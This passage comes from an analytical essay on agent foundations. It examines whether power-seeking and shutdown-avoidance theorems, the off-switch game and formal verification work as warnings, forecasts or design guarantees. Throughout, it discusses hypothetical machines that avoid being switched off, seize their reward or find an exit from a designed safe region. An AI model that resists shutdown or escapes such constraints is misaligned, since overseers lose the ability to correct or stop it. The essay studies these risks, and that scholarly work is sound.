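Roussos also criticises economists who justify transitivity as a norm and then use it to predict behaviour. He thinks they should instead claim that people's preferences are approximately transitive, perhaps because people accept the norm. The coherence argument about AI has the same gap between norm and prediction. Closing it takes evidence like Mazeika and colleagues' finding that large models rarely have cyclic preferences, rather than a proof that such preferences are irrational.

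### What different uses require

Researchers use the results of agent foundations as standards, as predictions and as designs, and each use requires something different:

| Use | Examples | What the user has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The axioms of expected utility in philosophy; logical induction | Agents should meet the standard, and it doesn't depend on assumptions that nobody recommends |
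| Prediction | Coherence arguments about AI; the claim that AIXI-like agents would seize their reward | Real machines are similar enough to the ideal agents to behave in the same way |
| Design | The off-switch game; incomplete preferences as a way to ensure shutdown | The finished machine meets the conditions, even if its designers make mistakes |

The same result can appear in more than one row. AIXI, for example, is both Hutter's definition of ideal intelligent behaviour and a common basis for predictions. Bales's advice to use several formal models side by side mainly concerns prediction.

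Thorstad draws two lessons about method from the failures he finds in arguments about power-seeking. One is that anyone who predicts power-seeking should explain what they mean by power and how power-seeking in that sense leads to catastrophe. He notes that Bales distinguishes three senses in which AI might disempower humanity, some of which could fall well short of an existential catastrophe, and that Turner and colleagues' definition of power matches none of them.

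The other lesson, which Thorstad calls "nothing from nothing", is that without substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like or what they want, nobody can show that they will seek power in a harmful way. Thorstad builds on Gallow's work here and disagrees with the many authors who think the argument needs few such assumptions. Depending on the argument, the assumptions might concern a system's architecture, its ability to learn values or the environment in which developers train it.

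This seems to conflict with another defence of theorems, that weak premises let them carry over to real systems. *Failure might imply existential catastrophe* argues that theorems could meet the high standards that AI safety demands if their preconditions describe real systems well, which it calls "a non trivial assumption". If all the premises are true of a machine, the conclusion is true too, and there is nothing to relax. But premises can be too weak to be useful. Shah's construction assumes so little about a policy that it covers every real machine and rules out no behaviour. To get a prediction, a theorist has to add premises and check them against real machines.

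### A warning, a forecast and a guarantee

Turner and colleagues' theorem about preserving options has three uses, and the need to relax its idealisations differs between them. In the earlier example of a machine that can switch itself off or enter a hub, 18 of the 24 possible orderings of the rewards favour the hub.

When the theorem is used only as a warning, its idealisations hardly need to be relaxed. Suppose a developer argues that a machine will never avoid shutdown unless someone gives it a desire to survive. The rewards in the example are attached only to places, yet most orders make avoiding "off" the best policy, and a single such order would be enough to refute the developer's claim. The critic doesn't have to show that real machines are optimal, because the developer's argument was supposed to cover optimal machines too. But the warning shows only that the argument has a gap,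 and the machine might still be safe. *Modeling versus Implementation* is therefore right about abstract models if "the plan will fail" means that the case for the plan fails.

A forecast that a real machine will resist shutdown needs much more. The forecaster has to estimate which goals training produces, show that the trained machine pursues them competently, and justify modelling shutdown as one state rather than four. If training makes "off" the most valued outcome 80% of the time, a competent machine avoids it in only 20% of cases, although the count is still 18 out of 24. However, a forecast may still be useful if it predicts a risk of 30% and the true figure is 20%, so partial relaxations such as Krakovna and Kramár's model of training are valuable even though they keep other idealisations.

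The same theorem could serve as a design guarantee. Thorstad introduced Dreamland, the network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, as an objection, but a designer might try to build it. With 100 states in Dreamland and three outside, about 29 of every 1,000 machines would stay outside even if the count were a true probability. That share would fall to about three in a million if Dreamland had a million states.

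But a larger Dreamland improves only the count. The designer would also have to show that training never produces one of the exceptions, that the machine values the states in Dreamland separately, and that this remains true as it becomes more capable. Most importantly, the machine must have no way out of Dreamland. An exit missing from the model wouldn't affect the warning and might slightly change the forecast, but it could invalidate the guarantee.

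Researchers disagree about whether anyone could meet such a burden. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that one kind of proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists still don't know what much of human RNA does. Omohundro, who now advocates formal methods for AI safety, claims only that if a system guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of it exists, and that making the proof explicit has many benefits where it is practical. He tells critics that he doesn't claim to be able to prove every safety property one might want. Any such proof would still rely on a model of the system and its surroundings, and someone would have to check that model.

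In the discussion of *a brief case for theorems*, a sceptic could not think of any field of security, from crash tests to nuclear launch codes, where proving theorems is very helpful. The reply was that computer security and the consensus mechanisms behind cryptocurrencies rely on proofs. In these fields, people write the code and can state precisely what it must never do. Developers of a trained network don't write its behaviour line by line, and nobody has defined "harmless" precisely enough to prove that a network meets the definition.
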